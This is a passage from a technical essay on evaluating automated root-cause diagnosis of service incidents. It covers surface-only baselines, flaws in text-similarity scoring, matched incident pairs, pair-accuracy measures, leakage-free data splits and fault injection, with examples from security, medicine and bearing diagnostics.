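When components were ranked by how rare their anomalies were, the first was the faulty one in two thirds of Bank incidents. A rule that always picks the first component would be right about that often without analyzing how the failure spread. Bank therefore looks fairly easy to solve from symptoms by this measure, at least when the task is only to name the component, although it looks almost impossible when judged by the size of anomalies. Evaluators should try several surface-only rules, because the failure of one is not enough to show that a benchmark requires a system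 to find causes.

Stating the rates did not stop Qwen3-4B from following a prominent symptom. In one incident, a fault on a machine in the cluster caused failures elsewhere, and the website's front end logged two errors. The machine's available memory had dropped to a level never seen in a fault-free window. Qwen3-4B mentioned the machine in seven of eight responses but chose it as the cause in only one. The response Lee and colleagues print gives the front end as the cause because the error messages came from there.

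The rates also need enough history and can become outdated when the workload or configuration changes. In this study, the fault-free windows included periods after each incident, which a deployed system would not have. Lee and colleagues did not test the method with only earlier data.

### Answers that restate the symptom

When a system writes its diagnosis as text, the scoring method can reward it for describing symptoms. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They edited the incident summaries to remove sentences that revealed the cause or repair, then asked eight language models to write the root cause. They scored the answers by how closely the text matched what the engineers had written, as the earlier GPT-4 study of cloud incidents did.

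Tran and colleagues point out that engineers often describe a root cause in the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The incident summary usually includes A, so a model can copy A, guess B wrongly and still match much of the reference text.

One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If the sequence has *L* words, the answer *m* and the reference *n*, the balanced form of the score is

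ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference is "File uploads failed due to a load balancer change". These invented answers would receive the following scores:

| Answer | Correct cause? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| File uploads failed due to a database error | No | 0.71 |
| A load balancer change | Yes | 0.62 |
| The load balancer was misconfigured | Yes | 0.29 |

The wrong answer scores highest because it repeats the symptom. The same pattern appeared with a real incident in the benchmark, in which a configuration change in a load balancer prevented Google customers from attaching files to support requests. A model correctly described the upload failure but blamed a backend service, an interface or a database. Tran and colleagues report that its answer still scored highly.

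BERTScore, which compares word vectors and can recognise different wordings of the same idea, did not solve the problem. Tran and colleagues manually checked 375 root causes written by three of the models for 125 incidents. They judged only 99 (26.4%) correct, and only seven of these matched the reference precisely. Yet the three models' average BERTScores for the five sources were between 78.8 and 82.0 out of 100. Across all eight models, the averages ranged from 77.5 to 82.0.

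Small gains in these scores are therefore hard to interpret. When Tran and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five similar past incidents, its average BERTScore rose from 81.7 to 82.4 on Azure incidents and from 79.8 to 80.9 on GitHub incidents. As in the earlier GPT-4 study, the past incidents may have improved the wording more than the diagnosis.

A surface-only baseline for this benchmark would submit the incident summary as the diagnosis, to measure how well a system can score by repeating the symptom. Tran and colleagues did not include one. Their manual check is better evidence of whether the models found the causes, but it cannot show why they failed. The models had only a short description of each incident, and many descriptions may not have contained enough evidence to identify the cause.

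## Testing with cases that look alike but have different causes

Pairs of incidents with the same symptoms but different causes, such as the email service's two kinds of stuck submission queue, test reliance on surface similarity more directly than a whole benchmark does. A system that identifies the right cause for both incidents must have used something besides the shared symptoms, unless it guessed.

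*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) introduced a test of this kind for language tasks. An expert takes an example from a test set and makes a small change that reverses the correct answer. In one example, a model must judge whether a sentence about two chow dogs is true of an image. Replacing the dogs with cats in the sentence makes it false but leaves most of its wording intact, so a shortcut based on the wording gives the same answer. A model passes only if it is right on every version. On ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on these contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues caution that although a contrast set can reveal a wrong decision rule, passing it doesn't confirm that a model's rule is right, because the set never covers all the similar inputs.

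As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark of matched pairs for service incidents. *From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) comes close. In its invented scenarios, the candidate components have the same kinds of attributes, and only their written descriptions show which one failed. But one shared database is among the root causes in every scenario, so a system could learn to name it without reading the descriptions.

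### Building pairs from incident records

Real incident records contain cases suitable for these tests. *Diviner* (2026) describes a group of incidents in which a service that runs machine learning models suddenly rejected more requests and its processes kept terminating. The cause could be a failure in another service, test traffic, a configuration change or incompatible requests, and identifying each one required different evidence.

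The team should first choose the surface features, such as the alert type, the affected service, the most frequent error message and the loudest metric. It should finalize this list before running the system under test. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model's errors to select examples, because the test would then reflect that model's weaknesses.

The team then looks for incidents that agree on these features but have different recorded causes. Categories such as the alert type should match exactly, while numbers such as the error rate can differ within a set tolerance. If each incident is used only once, the rarer cause limits the number of pairs. In the invented record of pool and certificate faults, 171 pool incidents and 18 certificate incidents had timeouts, so there can be at most 18 pairs. Reusing incidents gives up to 3,078 pairs, but they still contain only 18 independent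 examples of a certificate fault.

Next, engineers have to confirm both causes without relying on the system's diagnosis. A successful repair or a label such as "rebooted server" is not enough to confirm a cause. Having a language model confirm the causes instead is risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) explains that the models that validate a benchmark resemble the models it will test. If they share preferences, validation can remove the items that the tested models would get wrong.

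Finally, the team checks that evidence distinguishing the causes was available at diagnosis time. It cuts off each record at the moment the system would have had to answer, removes everything engineers added later, and searches the rest for that evidence. An anomaly alone is not enough. In the Bank dataset, *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* found that the two components whose requests nearly always looked slow were the root cause in only 7–14% of incidents.

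A practical check is to give engineers the two shortened records and the two causes and ask them to match them. They would get half of the pairs right by guessing, so the check needs many pairs or several engineers. Pairs they cannot match belong in a separate set, where the system's best response is to report low confidence.

Some newer datasets make this step easier. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) presents one dataset that lists the key evidence for each incident and another that records the causal chain. It also warns that some injected faults trigger an alert but leave too little telemetry for even an expert to reconstruct what happened.

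A *reverse pair* is two incidents with the same root cause but different symptoms. For example, an expired certificate might cause timeouts in one service and login errors in another, and the system should name the certificate both times. Reverse pairs test whether a system recognises a known cause when the symptoms are unfamiliar. They also help detect a system that has improved on matched pairs only by learning to change its diagnosis whenever any detail changes.

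### Measuring reliance

Five measures describe the results for *N* pairs:

- case accuracy = right answers / 2N
- pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / N
- same-answer rate = pairs with the same answer for both incidents / N
- worst-group accuracy = the lowest value, over all groups, of right answers in the group / incidents in the group
- confident-error share = wrong answers with confidence of at least 0.9 / all wrong answers

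The two incidents in a matched pair have different causes, so a system that gives the same answer for both must get at least one wrong. Pair accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the same-answer rate. In a reverse pair, where the incidents share a cause, the system should give the same correct answer for both. A group can be any combination of symptom and cause, such as timeouts caused by certificate faults.

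Suppose a system diagnoses 100 matched pairs, each with one pool fault and one certificate fault, and can choose from a longer list of causes. This invented result shows how far case accuracy and pair accuracy can diverge:

| Result for the pair | Pairs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 22 | 44 |
| One right | 70 | 70 |
| Neither right | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 114 |

Case accuracy is 114/200 = 57%, while pair accuracy is 22/100 = 22%. Suppose also that in the 70 pairs with one right answer, the system was right about the pool fault in 62 and the certificate fault in 8. Its accuracy is then 84% on pool faults and 30% on certificate faults, so worst-group accuracy is 30%. If it gave the same answer to both cases in 66 pairs, the same-answer rate is 66%. If 60 of its 86 wrong answers had a confidence of at least 0.9, the confident-error share is 70%. This share needs to be reported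 with the confidence of right answers, because a system that always gives a confidence of 0.95 has a share of 100% however accurate it is.

A model that can't use the evidence distinguishing the two incidents has the same information about both, so it gives the same answer. If that answer is always one of the two true causes, the model scores 50% on individual cases and 0% on pairs. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026), a study of abusive language in mixed Hindi and English, uses pair consistency for the same reason. In real incidents, irrelevant differences may make such a model vary its answers, so it can get a few pairs right by chance.

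Guessing at random between the two true causes also scores 50% on cases, but 25% on pairs. If the invented system only had to choose between those two causes, its 22% is no better than guessing. If it had to choose among dozens of possible causes, random guessing would score close to zero on pairs, and 22% would be evidence of some ability. For 100 independent pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 22% runs from about 15% to 31%.

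### Results from security and medicine

Security researchers use pairs of functions to test models that look for flaws in source code. Each pair contains a function with a security flaw and its repaired version. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that on 435 such pairs, a model that flags every function reaches an F1 score of 0.67 but a pair accuracy of zero. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) compared the two measures in 42 combinations and found that F1 was higher by 0.29 to 0.59, with a median difference of 0.44.

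Pair accuracy can also show improvements that standard measures miss. In *PatchCon* (2026), CodeBERT, a language model for source code, had a pair accuracy of only 0.05. Giving it pairs of functions as input raised this to 0.09 without consistently improving the standard measures. Further changes raised pair accuracy to as much as 0.27.

Security alerts also contain natural matched pairs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes *benign triggers*, alerts in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate. An analyst can dismiss them only after checking the local context. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms. GPT-4o-mini correctly classified 86% of the attacks and 64% of the false alarms, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified all the attacks and 92% of the false alarms.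 Because the alerts were not matched by symptom, the results show that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards "attack", but not which features misled it.

The closest large test of diagnosis comes from medicine. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases for *MedEinst*. They started with cases in which two diseases had almost equal probability in a medical dataset. A language model then replaced the findings that supported the original disease with findings that supported the other, and kept the rest of the description. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and considered 96.1% valid.

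| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Old diagnosis repeated on the altered case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

The last column covers only pairs in which the model got the original case right. In these pairs, GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time, gave the correct new one 29% of the time, and named another disease in the remaining 19%. Repeating the old diagnosis is the error we would expect from a model that relies on the unchanged part of the description.

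Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more susceptible, because the two with the best scores on the original cases also repeated the old diagnosis in more than half of these pairs. But GPT-5 had the highest pair accuracy of all the models tested without an added agent framework, so the conclusion depends on which measure is used. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also on the panel of models that approved the altered cases. They were apparently better at confirming a proposed diagnosis than at reaching it themselves.

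### Changing one feature at a time

Where matched pairs are scarce, evaluators can remove a feature from an incident, or replace its value with one from another incident, and run the system again:

change rate = incidents whose diagnosis changes / incidents altered

A system that diagnoses pool faults from the right evidence should rarely change its answer when evaluators change the service name, but it should often do so when they change the pool gauge from full to not full. A language model's answers can vary between runs even on the same input, so evaluators also need to rerun the unaltered incidents.

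*DataTrace* (2026) hid evidence from an agent that traces errors in data systems to their source. In 55 tasks, the first time a query returned each key piece of evidence, the test replaced the result with a message that access was restricted. With nothing hidden, the agent had found the right cause and visited at least half of the key evidence in 17 runs. Hiding the evidence changed its answer in only 2 of those 17.

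This low rate does not show that the agent ignored the evidence, because other records may have contained the same information. For example, a log message might still report a full connection pool after someone removes the gauge. *DataTrace* names this redundancy as a possible explanation, and notes that it did not repeat the normal runs to measure how much the answers varied on their own.

*Permutation importance* applies the idea to a whole dataset. The evaluator shuffles one feature's values among all incidents and measures the loss of accuracy:

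importance of a feature = accuracy on the original data − accuracy after shuffling it

In the old record of pool and certificate faults, shuffling gives timeouts an importance of zero for the timeouts-only model. Of the 11 incidents without timeouts, 9 were pool faults, so the model predicts a pool fault whether or not requests time out, and shuffling cannot change its prediction. The measure therefore doesn't reveal the model's weakness, which is that it depends on how often each fault occurred in the past. Like removing a feature, shuffling can also underrate a feature when another one carries the same information.

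Attribution maps score each part of the input, such as a log line, by its influence on the output. They can expose suspicious features, as when security researchers found that brackets and commas influenced a flaw detector. However, *Seeing the Needle in the Haystack* (2026) notes growing evidence that attention weights and similar scores do not always reflect what a model based its decision on. To test this, it proposes removing the log entry with the highest weight. If the prediction barely changes, the model probably did not rely on that entry, although the prediction can also stay the same because other entries contain the same information.

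Altered incidents may also describe something that could never happen. When a connection pool is full, requests wait, the database has many open connections, and errors appear in the logs. Changing only the connection pool gauge produces a record whose measurements contradict one another, and a system's answer to that record is weak evidence of how it handles real incidents. Shuffling causes the same problem because it combines measurements from unrelated incidents.

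For *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers inserted misleading findings into 1,050 medical cases. Reviewers checked that the findings were clinically coherent, possible at that point in the case and free of information from later in it. They also checked that the original decisive evidence was still the earliest point at which a reader could identify the right diagnosis. An operations team altering an incident could similarly replace all the linked measurements together to keep them consistent. Naturally occurring pairs and deliberately injected faults avoid inconsistent measurements because the running system produces all of them.

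Evaluators can also read an agent's record to see which evidence it retrieved. In one case from *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), an agent correctly reported that a service was selecting containers by the wrong label, but it had never retrieved the containers' labels. Evaluators could test whether the agent was guessing by giving it a case that looks the same but has correct labels.

### Unused evidence and ambiguous data

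A system can collect the right evidence and still make the wrong diagnosis. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven language models could find hidden faults in simulated networks of 20 genes, where different faults could produce the same visible traits. Because the researchers could simulate every permitted experiment, they knew that the available evidence was enough to identify the fault in 53 of the 60 networks. In 43 networks, at least one experiment could separate the true fault from an alternative. The models ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these networks, but gave the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions.

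To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of completed investigations. When the prompt stated the two possible faults and the result each would produce in every experiment, accuracy was 88–100%. Without those expected results, it fell to 51–74%. So the models could find the decisive result, but had trouble working out what each fault should have caused. Testers could provide the same help with matched incident pairs, for example by stating what the pool gauge should read under each cause. Real telemetry is noisier than these simulations, so the size of the effect may differ.

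In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (July 2026), Gopal and Krishnan tried to separate errors caused by unused evidence from those caused by ambiguous data in OpenRCA's Market dataset. An agent using GPT-5.2 tried to diagnose 70 injected faults. A second agent then received the correct answers and tried to build a chain of evidence to each one from the telemetry. The researchers counted the first agent's error as a *reasoning gap* if the second agent found the necessary signal, and as *data ambiguity* if no source available to the second agent contained it.

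| Part of the diagnosis | Right | Reasoning gap | Data ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Time of onset | 31 | 38 | 1 |

Of the 130 wrong answers, 120 (92%) were due to reasoning gaps and 10 (8%) to ambiguous data. Counted by incident, 14 diagnoses were right in all three parts, 28 had only reasoning gaps, one had only ambiguous data, and 27 were mixed. At least 18 of the mixed diagnoses combined right answers with reasoning gaps, because at most nine could have included an error due to ambiguous data.

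In one example of a reasoning gap, the shipping service read at least 2,410 MB from disk per measurement. The agent described this only as "very large fs reads". It dismissed the service because its symptoms began later than those of other services, and blamed the checkout service, whose reads were about 1/155 as large. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) likewise attributes agents' wrong diagnoses to how they handle decisive evidence. In one of its incidents, an agent focused on an advertising service that was always noisy and never examined the database component that had failed.

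The 8% figure for ambiguity is a lower bound because the second agent knew the answer. It could build a plausible chain to the true cause even if the same telemetry supported another cause equally well, and the study would count the case as a reasoning gap. The faulty component had anomalous metrics in 69 of the 70 cases, so the agent almost always had material for such a chain. In 26 cases, a second fault injected in the same half-hour window added more anomalies.

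Two site reliability engineers checked a sample of 30 classifications, and their labels agreed well with the second agent's (Cohen's kappa 0.70 and 0.92). But the engineers also saw the correct answers, so their agreement does not remove this bias. Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that their audit does not test whether someone could identify the cause from the evidence alone.

A further experiment suggests that many reasoning gaps were real. The researchers used the audits to write rules about which signals distinguish which faults, then tested them on a second deployment of the same application. The agent gave fully correct answers in 28 of 78 cases with these rules, 15 with rules written only from the names of faults and metrics, and 11 with no rules. Some of the audit-based rules concerned timing or how to choose between candidates, so better use of discriminating evidence may not explain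 the whole gain. Engineers would have to diagnose the remaining 50 cases without seeing the answers to find out how many were ambiguous.

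## Testing on later incidents, new faults and unseen systems

Matched pairs take a lot of work to build, but a team can also test for shortcuts with the incident record it already has. It can train the system on one part of the record and test it on another where the correlation behind a shortcut may not hold, such as a later month or a different service.

### Why a random split flatters a model

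A random split assigns each incident report to the training or test set by chance, so reports of the same outage can end up in both. Suppose an outage produced five reports and each independently has an 80% chance of entering the training set. If one report is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%. The model can then diagnose the test report correctly by recognising the outage, even if it could not diagnose a different outage with the same cause.

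A random split also lets the model learn from incidents that happened after the one it has to diagnose. In the pool and certificate example, timeouts came from 171 pool faults and 18 certificate faults in the old period, and from 19 pool faults and 162 certificate faults in the new one. Suppose the input also includes the software's release number, which changed when engineers fixed the pool bug. A model trained on a random mix of both periods can learn to blame the pool under the old release and the certificate under the new one, which is right for 333 of the 370 incidents, or 90%. A model trained only on the old period blames the pool every time, which is right for 19 of the 181 new incidents, or 10.5%.

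### Four ways to split the record

| Split by | What the test set contains | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Incidents after a certain date | Correlations that held only for a while, such as between a release and a cause |
| Cause | All incidents with certain causes | Giving a familiar symptom a familiar cause, whatever the evidence |
| Service or system | All incidents from certain services | Service names, local wording and local fault rates |
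| Symptom-cause combination | Incidents that pair a certain symptom with a certain cause | Treating a symptom as proof of its usual cause |

When incidents are split by cause, the causes in the test set don't appear in the training set. A classifier that can only choose from the training causes will always be wrong, so evaluators should measure how often it names an old cause with high confidence. An agent with tools may still find the new cause by investigating. The team has to hold out all the names for a cause together. If the same cause is labeled "full disk" in the training set and "I/O bottleneck" in the test set, it is not new.

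Splitting data by system matters most for a model meant for reuse on other systems. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) simulated data from several sources and found that a random split, which mixes the sources, gave overoptimistic scores, especially when the sources differed widely. Published evaluations do not always split by system. *RuntimeSlicer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that converts metrics, logs and traces into one embedding for use on different systems. Its preliminary test uses the AIOps 2022 dataset, which the paper also lists as a source of training data, and it reports no result for a system absent from training.

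Holding out combinations of symptom and cause is the most direct test of reliance on symptoms. The training set still contains the symptom with other causes and the cause with other symptoms, so neither is new to the model. For example, a model could be trained on certificate faults that caused login errors and pool faults that caused timeouts, then tested on certificate faults that caused timeouts. Published results from such tests on service incidents are hard to find.

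Holding out the 18 certificate faults with timeouts from the old record leaves only pool faults among the training incidents with timeouts, so the split turns a strong correlation between timeouts and pool faults into a perfect one. It also leaves only two certificate faults to learn from. The test needs a record in which each cause has produced several different symptoms.

### A time split that respects when the diagnosis became known

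Splitting incidents by start date alone can still leak information. Suppose an incident starts on 1 March and engineers confirm its cause on 20 March. A split at 5 March would put the confirmed cause in the training set, even though a system diagnosing a similar incident on 10 March could not have been trained on it. The delay matters because similar incidents often occur close together, as they did at the email service.

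A stricter procedure has six steps:

1. For each incident, record when it started, when the system would have had to answer, and when engineers confirmed the cause.
2. Group the reports that belong to one outage, and keep each group on one side of the split.
3. Choose a cutoff date. Train only on incidents whose causes engineers had confirmed by then, with the reports and labels as they stood on that date.
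4. Test on outages that started after the cutoff, using only the evidence available when the system would have had to answer.
5. Apply the same cutoff to everything else the system learns from data, including the embedding model, the store of past incidents and any alert thresholds.
6. Repeat with later cutoffs and report the spread of the scores.

Incidents that started before the cutoff but had no confirmed cause by then go into neither set. Step 5 is easy to miss, and the Dataverse and Bank studies both used some data from after the incidents they tested. A language model may also have read public reports of the test incidents during its own training, so the test incidents should be more recent than its training data.

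Some deployed systems add each diagnosis to their memory as soon as engineers confirm it. Evaluators can imitate this by giving each test incident its own cutoff.

### How much scores drop

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, compared random and time-based data splits for models that predict failures, not their causes. They used data on 627,000 jobs run on a Google computing cluster over 28 days and a year of disk records from the storage company Backblaze. With a random split, the average AUROC was 0.98 for jobs and 0.99 for disks. With a time-based split of the same proportions, it was 0.94 for jobs and 0.91 for disks.

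Lyu and colleagues also used later data to check whether the lower scores were more accurate. They set aside the second half of each dataset, split the first half into training and validation sets either randomly or by time, and compared each model's validation score with its score on the second half. In one test on the disk data, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) scored 0.986 on a random validation set but 0.923 on the later data, an overestimate of 0.063. With a time split, the two scores were 0.934 and 0.927, an overestimate of 0.007.

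They also retrained models before each test sample on every sample that had finished by then. These models had all the history available at the time, so a realistic evaluation should not give higher scores than theirs, but random splits usually did. One reason is that the monthly rate of disk failures fell from 0.19% to 0.02% over the year, and a random split includes data from later months in training. Researchers often call a distribution shift that develops over time *concept drift*.

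*Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) also found that, with training sets of the same size, most of the tested models for detecting abnormal behaviour in logs did worse when the data was split by time than when it was split at random.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) separates the effect of shared origin from the effect of time. Its models rank lines of code by how soon developers will remove them. They are scored by concordance, the share of pairs ranked in the right order, where 0.5 is chance. Concordance was 0.83 when the data was split by file, about 0.75 when all lines from one commit (a set of changes saved together) were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when the models were tested on later data. Shared commits account for about 0.08 of the 0.11 drop. Incident records from the same outage are related in a similar way, so a team that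 reports only a random split and a time split may blame drift for a drop that comes mostly from near-duplicates.

### The same bearing on both sides

This error is also well documented in industrial fault diagnosis. A bearing supports a rotating shaft, and a fault in its inner ring, outer ring or balls changes how the machine vibrates. Laboratories record many vibration signals from each bearing under different loads and speeds. If signals from one bearing appear in both the training and test sets, a model can identify the bearing and predict the fault paired with it in training, much as an incident classifier can identify a service.

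Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite earlier experiments in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when the data was split in a way meant to keep test bearings out of training. In a sample of 18 papers from 2025, eight still split the signals randomly and nine split them by an operating condition such as load. Both methods allow the same bearing to appear in the training and test data, and all 17 papers reported results above 97%. The remaining paper did not describe its split.

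In the earlier experiments, holding out some bearings left fewer to train on, so the model may have done worse because it had seen less variety. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set, comparing its performance on signals from bearings it had seen in training and from new ones. A smaller training set could not explain any difference between the two.

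In a simulation of 48 bearings, half of them faulty, three features carried weak evidence of a fault, and each bearing also had a feature of its own that identified it. The fault evidence alone allowed at most 90.3% accuracy. When the test samples came from the training bearings, two simple models exceeded this limit, which they could do only by recognising individual bearings. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, also scored higher than a small decision tree in this test, but the tree was better on new bearings once the models had at least four bearings to train on.

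On real data, the size of the problem depends on the dataset. In recordings from Paderborn University, models could reach almost 100% accuracy when the training and test sets shared bearings. With separate bearings, the best model had a macro AUROC (AUROC averaged over fault types) of 79.6%. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so these figures do not give the exact size of the drop. On recordings from the University of Ottawa, the best model reached a macro AUROC of 93.1% with separate bearings. The researchers suspect that much of the gap between the datasets comes from the lack of variety in the Paderborn selection, which has only 17 bearings, while the Ottawa data has 60 combinations of bearing and health state.

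Some datasets cannot be split cleanly into training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that this widely used dataset contains a single healthy bearing configuration, so any split of its signals causes a leak. Similarly, if a cause has occurred in only one outage, no split of the incident record can test whether a model would recognise that cause in another outage.

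### Choosing a method for a new system

A split by system can also test whether a benchmark's top-scoring method is a good choice for a particular system. Benchmarks often pool incidents from several systems into one accuracy score, and an engineer may pick the method with the highest score for their own system. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, June 2026) tested this practice on 778 incidents from 11 subsystems in three public benchmarks: OpenRCA, RCAEval and PetShop.

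Four methods had a result for every incident. BARO is a published method that looks for sudden changes in metrics. The other three are simple rules that each pick one service as the cause. The max-|Z| rule picks the service whose metric moved the most standard deviations from normal, alert-count picks the one with the most abnormal metrics, and CD-1min picks the one with the largest percentage change among metrics that pass two thresholds.

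For each pair of methods, the researchers left out one subsystem, chose the method with the higher pooled accuracy on the other ten, and applied it to the one they had left out. The cost of a wrong choice is the *regret*:

regret = accuracy of the better method on the left-out subsystem − accuracy of the chosen method there

For example, results on the other ten subsystems favored BARO over alert-count. But on Sock Shop, BARO was right in 20.0% of 125 incidents and alert-count in 44.8%. The regret is 24.8 percentage points, or 31 incidents. When the chosen method is the better one, the regret is zero.

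| Pair | Subsystems where each was better | Wrong choices, of 11 | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARO / max-\|Z\| | 3 / 8 | 3 | 7.7 |
| BARO / alert-count | 6 / 4, one tie | 4 | 24.8 |
| BARO / CD-1min | 5 / 6 | 4 | 15.4 |
| max-\|Z\| / alert-count | 10 / 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| max-\|Z\| / CD-1min | 6 / 5 | 5 | 16.8 |
| alert-count / CD-1min | 3 / 8 | 3 | 12.5 |

In all six pairs, each method was better on at least one subsystem, but some of these reversals are tiny. Max-|Z| beat alert-count on ten subsystems and lost on the eleventh by half a point. Of the seven wrong choices in BARO's comparisons with max-|Z| and alert-count, only the one on Sock Shop has a 95% confidence interval that clearly excludes zero. The 7.7 points in the first row come from two incidents out of 26.

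The variation between subsystems is still more than noise. BARO beat alert-count by 29.6 points on Online Boutique and lost to it by 24.8 points on Sock Shop, and chance would rarely produce either gap. In five of the six pairs, the difference between the methods also depended on the subsystem, according to a statistical test.

The largest figure, 24.8 points, may partly reflect the choice of input data. The Sock Shop incidents behind it appear to come from RE1, the metrics-only part of RCAEval. According to a later version of the audit, the researchers used the raw data files in their first runs on RE1, and noticed only because BARO's scores did not match the published ones. Switching between the two versions of the data reversed a comparison between two published methods.

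The audit shows that an evaluator's choice of method may not carry over to a new system. It does not show that a model learned a shortcut, because none of the four methods trains on labeled incidents. Outsiders can seldom repeat this analysis for other methods. The later version examined the data releases of 21 papers, and none included every method's answer to every incident in the paper's main comparison.

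### Finding the reason for a drop

A lower score on unseen incidents shows that a system is fragile, but not why. A new service may record different metrics, name them differently or have harder faults. Hu and colleagues found signs of such differences within OpenRCA. They used a statistic to measure how much the gaps between methods varied among its four subsystems. The number of abnormal metrics per incident, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for about 61% of that statistic, and the rest was still too large to attribute to chance.

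Comparing scores across several splits helps explain why a system fails. Suppose a system scores 85% on a random split, 76% on a random split that keeps each outage wholly in the training or test set, 74% on a time split, 72% on unseen services and 40% on unseen symptom-cause combinations. Near-duplicates probably explain the 9-point drop between the first two scores, while the passage of time and the change of service seem to matter little. The 40% score suggests that the system usually gives a symptom its most common cause. If the large drop had come on unseen services instead, service names or unfamiliar telemetry would be more likely explanations. A large drop only on new causes would suggest that the system cannot recognise when its past cases do not apply.

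Two further comparisons can test these interpretations. For the combinations, the team can train a second model on the same number of incidents, including some with the missing combination, and give both models the same test incidents. Harder test incidents then cannot explain a difference between the models. For an unseen service, the team can train another model on that service's own earlier incidents. If this model also does badly, the telemetry may lack the necessary evidence or the faults may be hard to diagnose. If it does well, the telemetry contains the evidence and the original model could not use it, perhaps only because the metrics had unfamiliar names.

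Each split leaves fewer incidents in each test set, which makes the accuracy estimates less certain. The email service had 11 incidents with an invalid customer setting in a year. If four of them fall after the cutoff and the system diagnoses two correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 15% to 85%. With 10 correct out of 20, the interval runs from 30% to 70%, and with 50 out of 100, from 40% to 60%. Comparing accuracy between two splits takes even more data, because both scores are uncertain. A drop from 80% to 60% is only about 1.4 standard errors with 20 incidents in each test set, but 3.2 with 100.

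The effective size of a test set depends on how many independent outages it covers, not how many reports it contains. In the Ottawa experiments, a test set of up to 240 vibration segments came from only 24 recordings, and many segments received nearly the same score. Holding out each cause or service in turn makes better use of a small record, because every incident serves as a test case once, but it can't add variety. The pooled-leaderboard audit covers 11 subsystems from three benchmarks and describes the number of independent units as closer to three than to 11.

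## Testing with faults injected on purpose

A team that tests with past incidents can't choose the conditions in which those incidents happened. For example, connection pools tend to fill up when traffic is heavy, so the telemetry of past pool faults also shows the effects of heavy traffic. In *fault injection*, the team causes a known fault on purpose in a running system, so it can choose both the fault and the conditions.

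### Setting the cause instead of observing it

In causal inference, do(C = c) means that someone has set the cause to *c*, while C = c means that they have only observed it. The same symptom can have a different probability in the two cases. If Z stands for the conditions that influence both the cause and the symptoms, such as traffic, then

P(S | C = c) = Σ_z P(S | c, z) · P(z | c)

P(S | do(C = c)) = Σ_z P(S | c, z) · P(z)

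Observed incidents occur under the conditions that usually accompany their cause, P(z | c). When a team injects a fault, it chooses the conditions and can draw them from the same distribution, P(z), for every cause.

Suppose 90% of past pool faults but only 30% of past certificate faults happened in heavy traffic. Suppose also that processor use is high in 80% of heavy-traffic periods and 10% of normal ones, whatever the fault. High processor use then accompanied 73% of the pool faults and 31% of the certificate faults, so a classifier could learn it as a sign of a pool fault. If the team injects each fault equally often in heavy and normal traffic, high processor use accompanies 45% of the faults of each type. It then no longer helps the classifier tell them apart, but the pool gauge and the certificate's expiry date still do.

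The team also knows exactly when the fault began and has telemetry from just before it. Benchmarks don't always include this information. Gopal and Krishnan point out that OpenRCA provides neither the time of each injection nor a verified fault-free period. This rules out most of the diagnosis methods they discuss, though not BARO, and means that systems have to infer when each fault started.

### The test, step by step

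The test described here compares two runs of a system that differ only in the injected fault. It is based on causal testing, a debugging method by Johnson, Brun and Meliou (2020) that compares program executions with minimal differences.

1. Choose the surface features that must match and how closely, as for matched pairs from incident records.
2. Start a copy of the system, replay a recorded load, and collect telemetry without a fault.
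3. Inject fault A at a set moment. Check that it took effect and that users would have noticed, for example from the share of failed requests.
4. Restore the copy to its starting state, replay the same load, and inject fault B at the same moment, with the same checks.
5. Keep the two runs as a pair only if their surface features match.
6. Remove anything the injection tool wrote into the telemetry, which would reveal the answer.
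7. Have the system diagnose both runs, several times each, and compare the answers.

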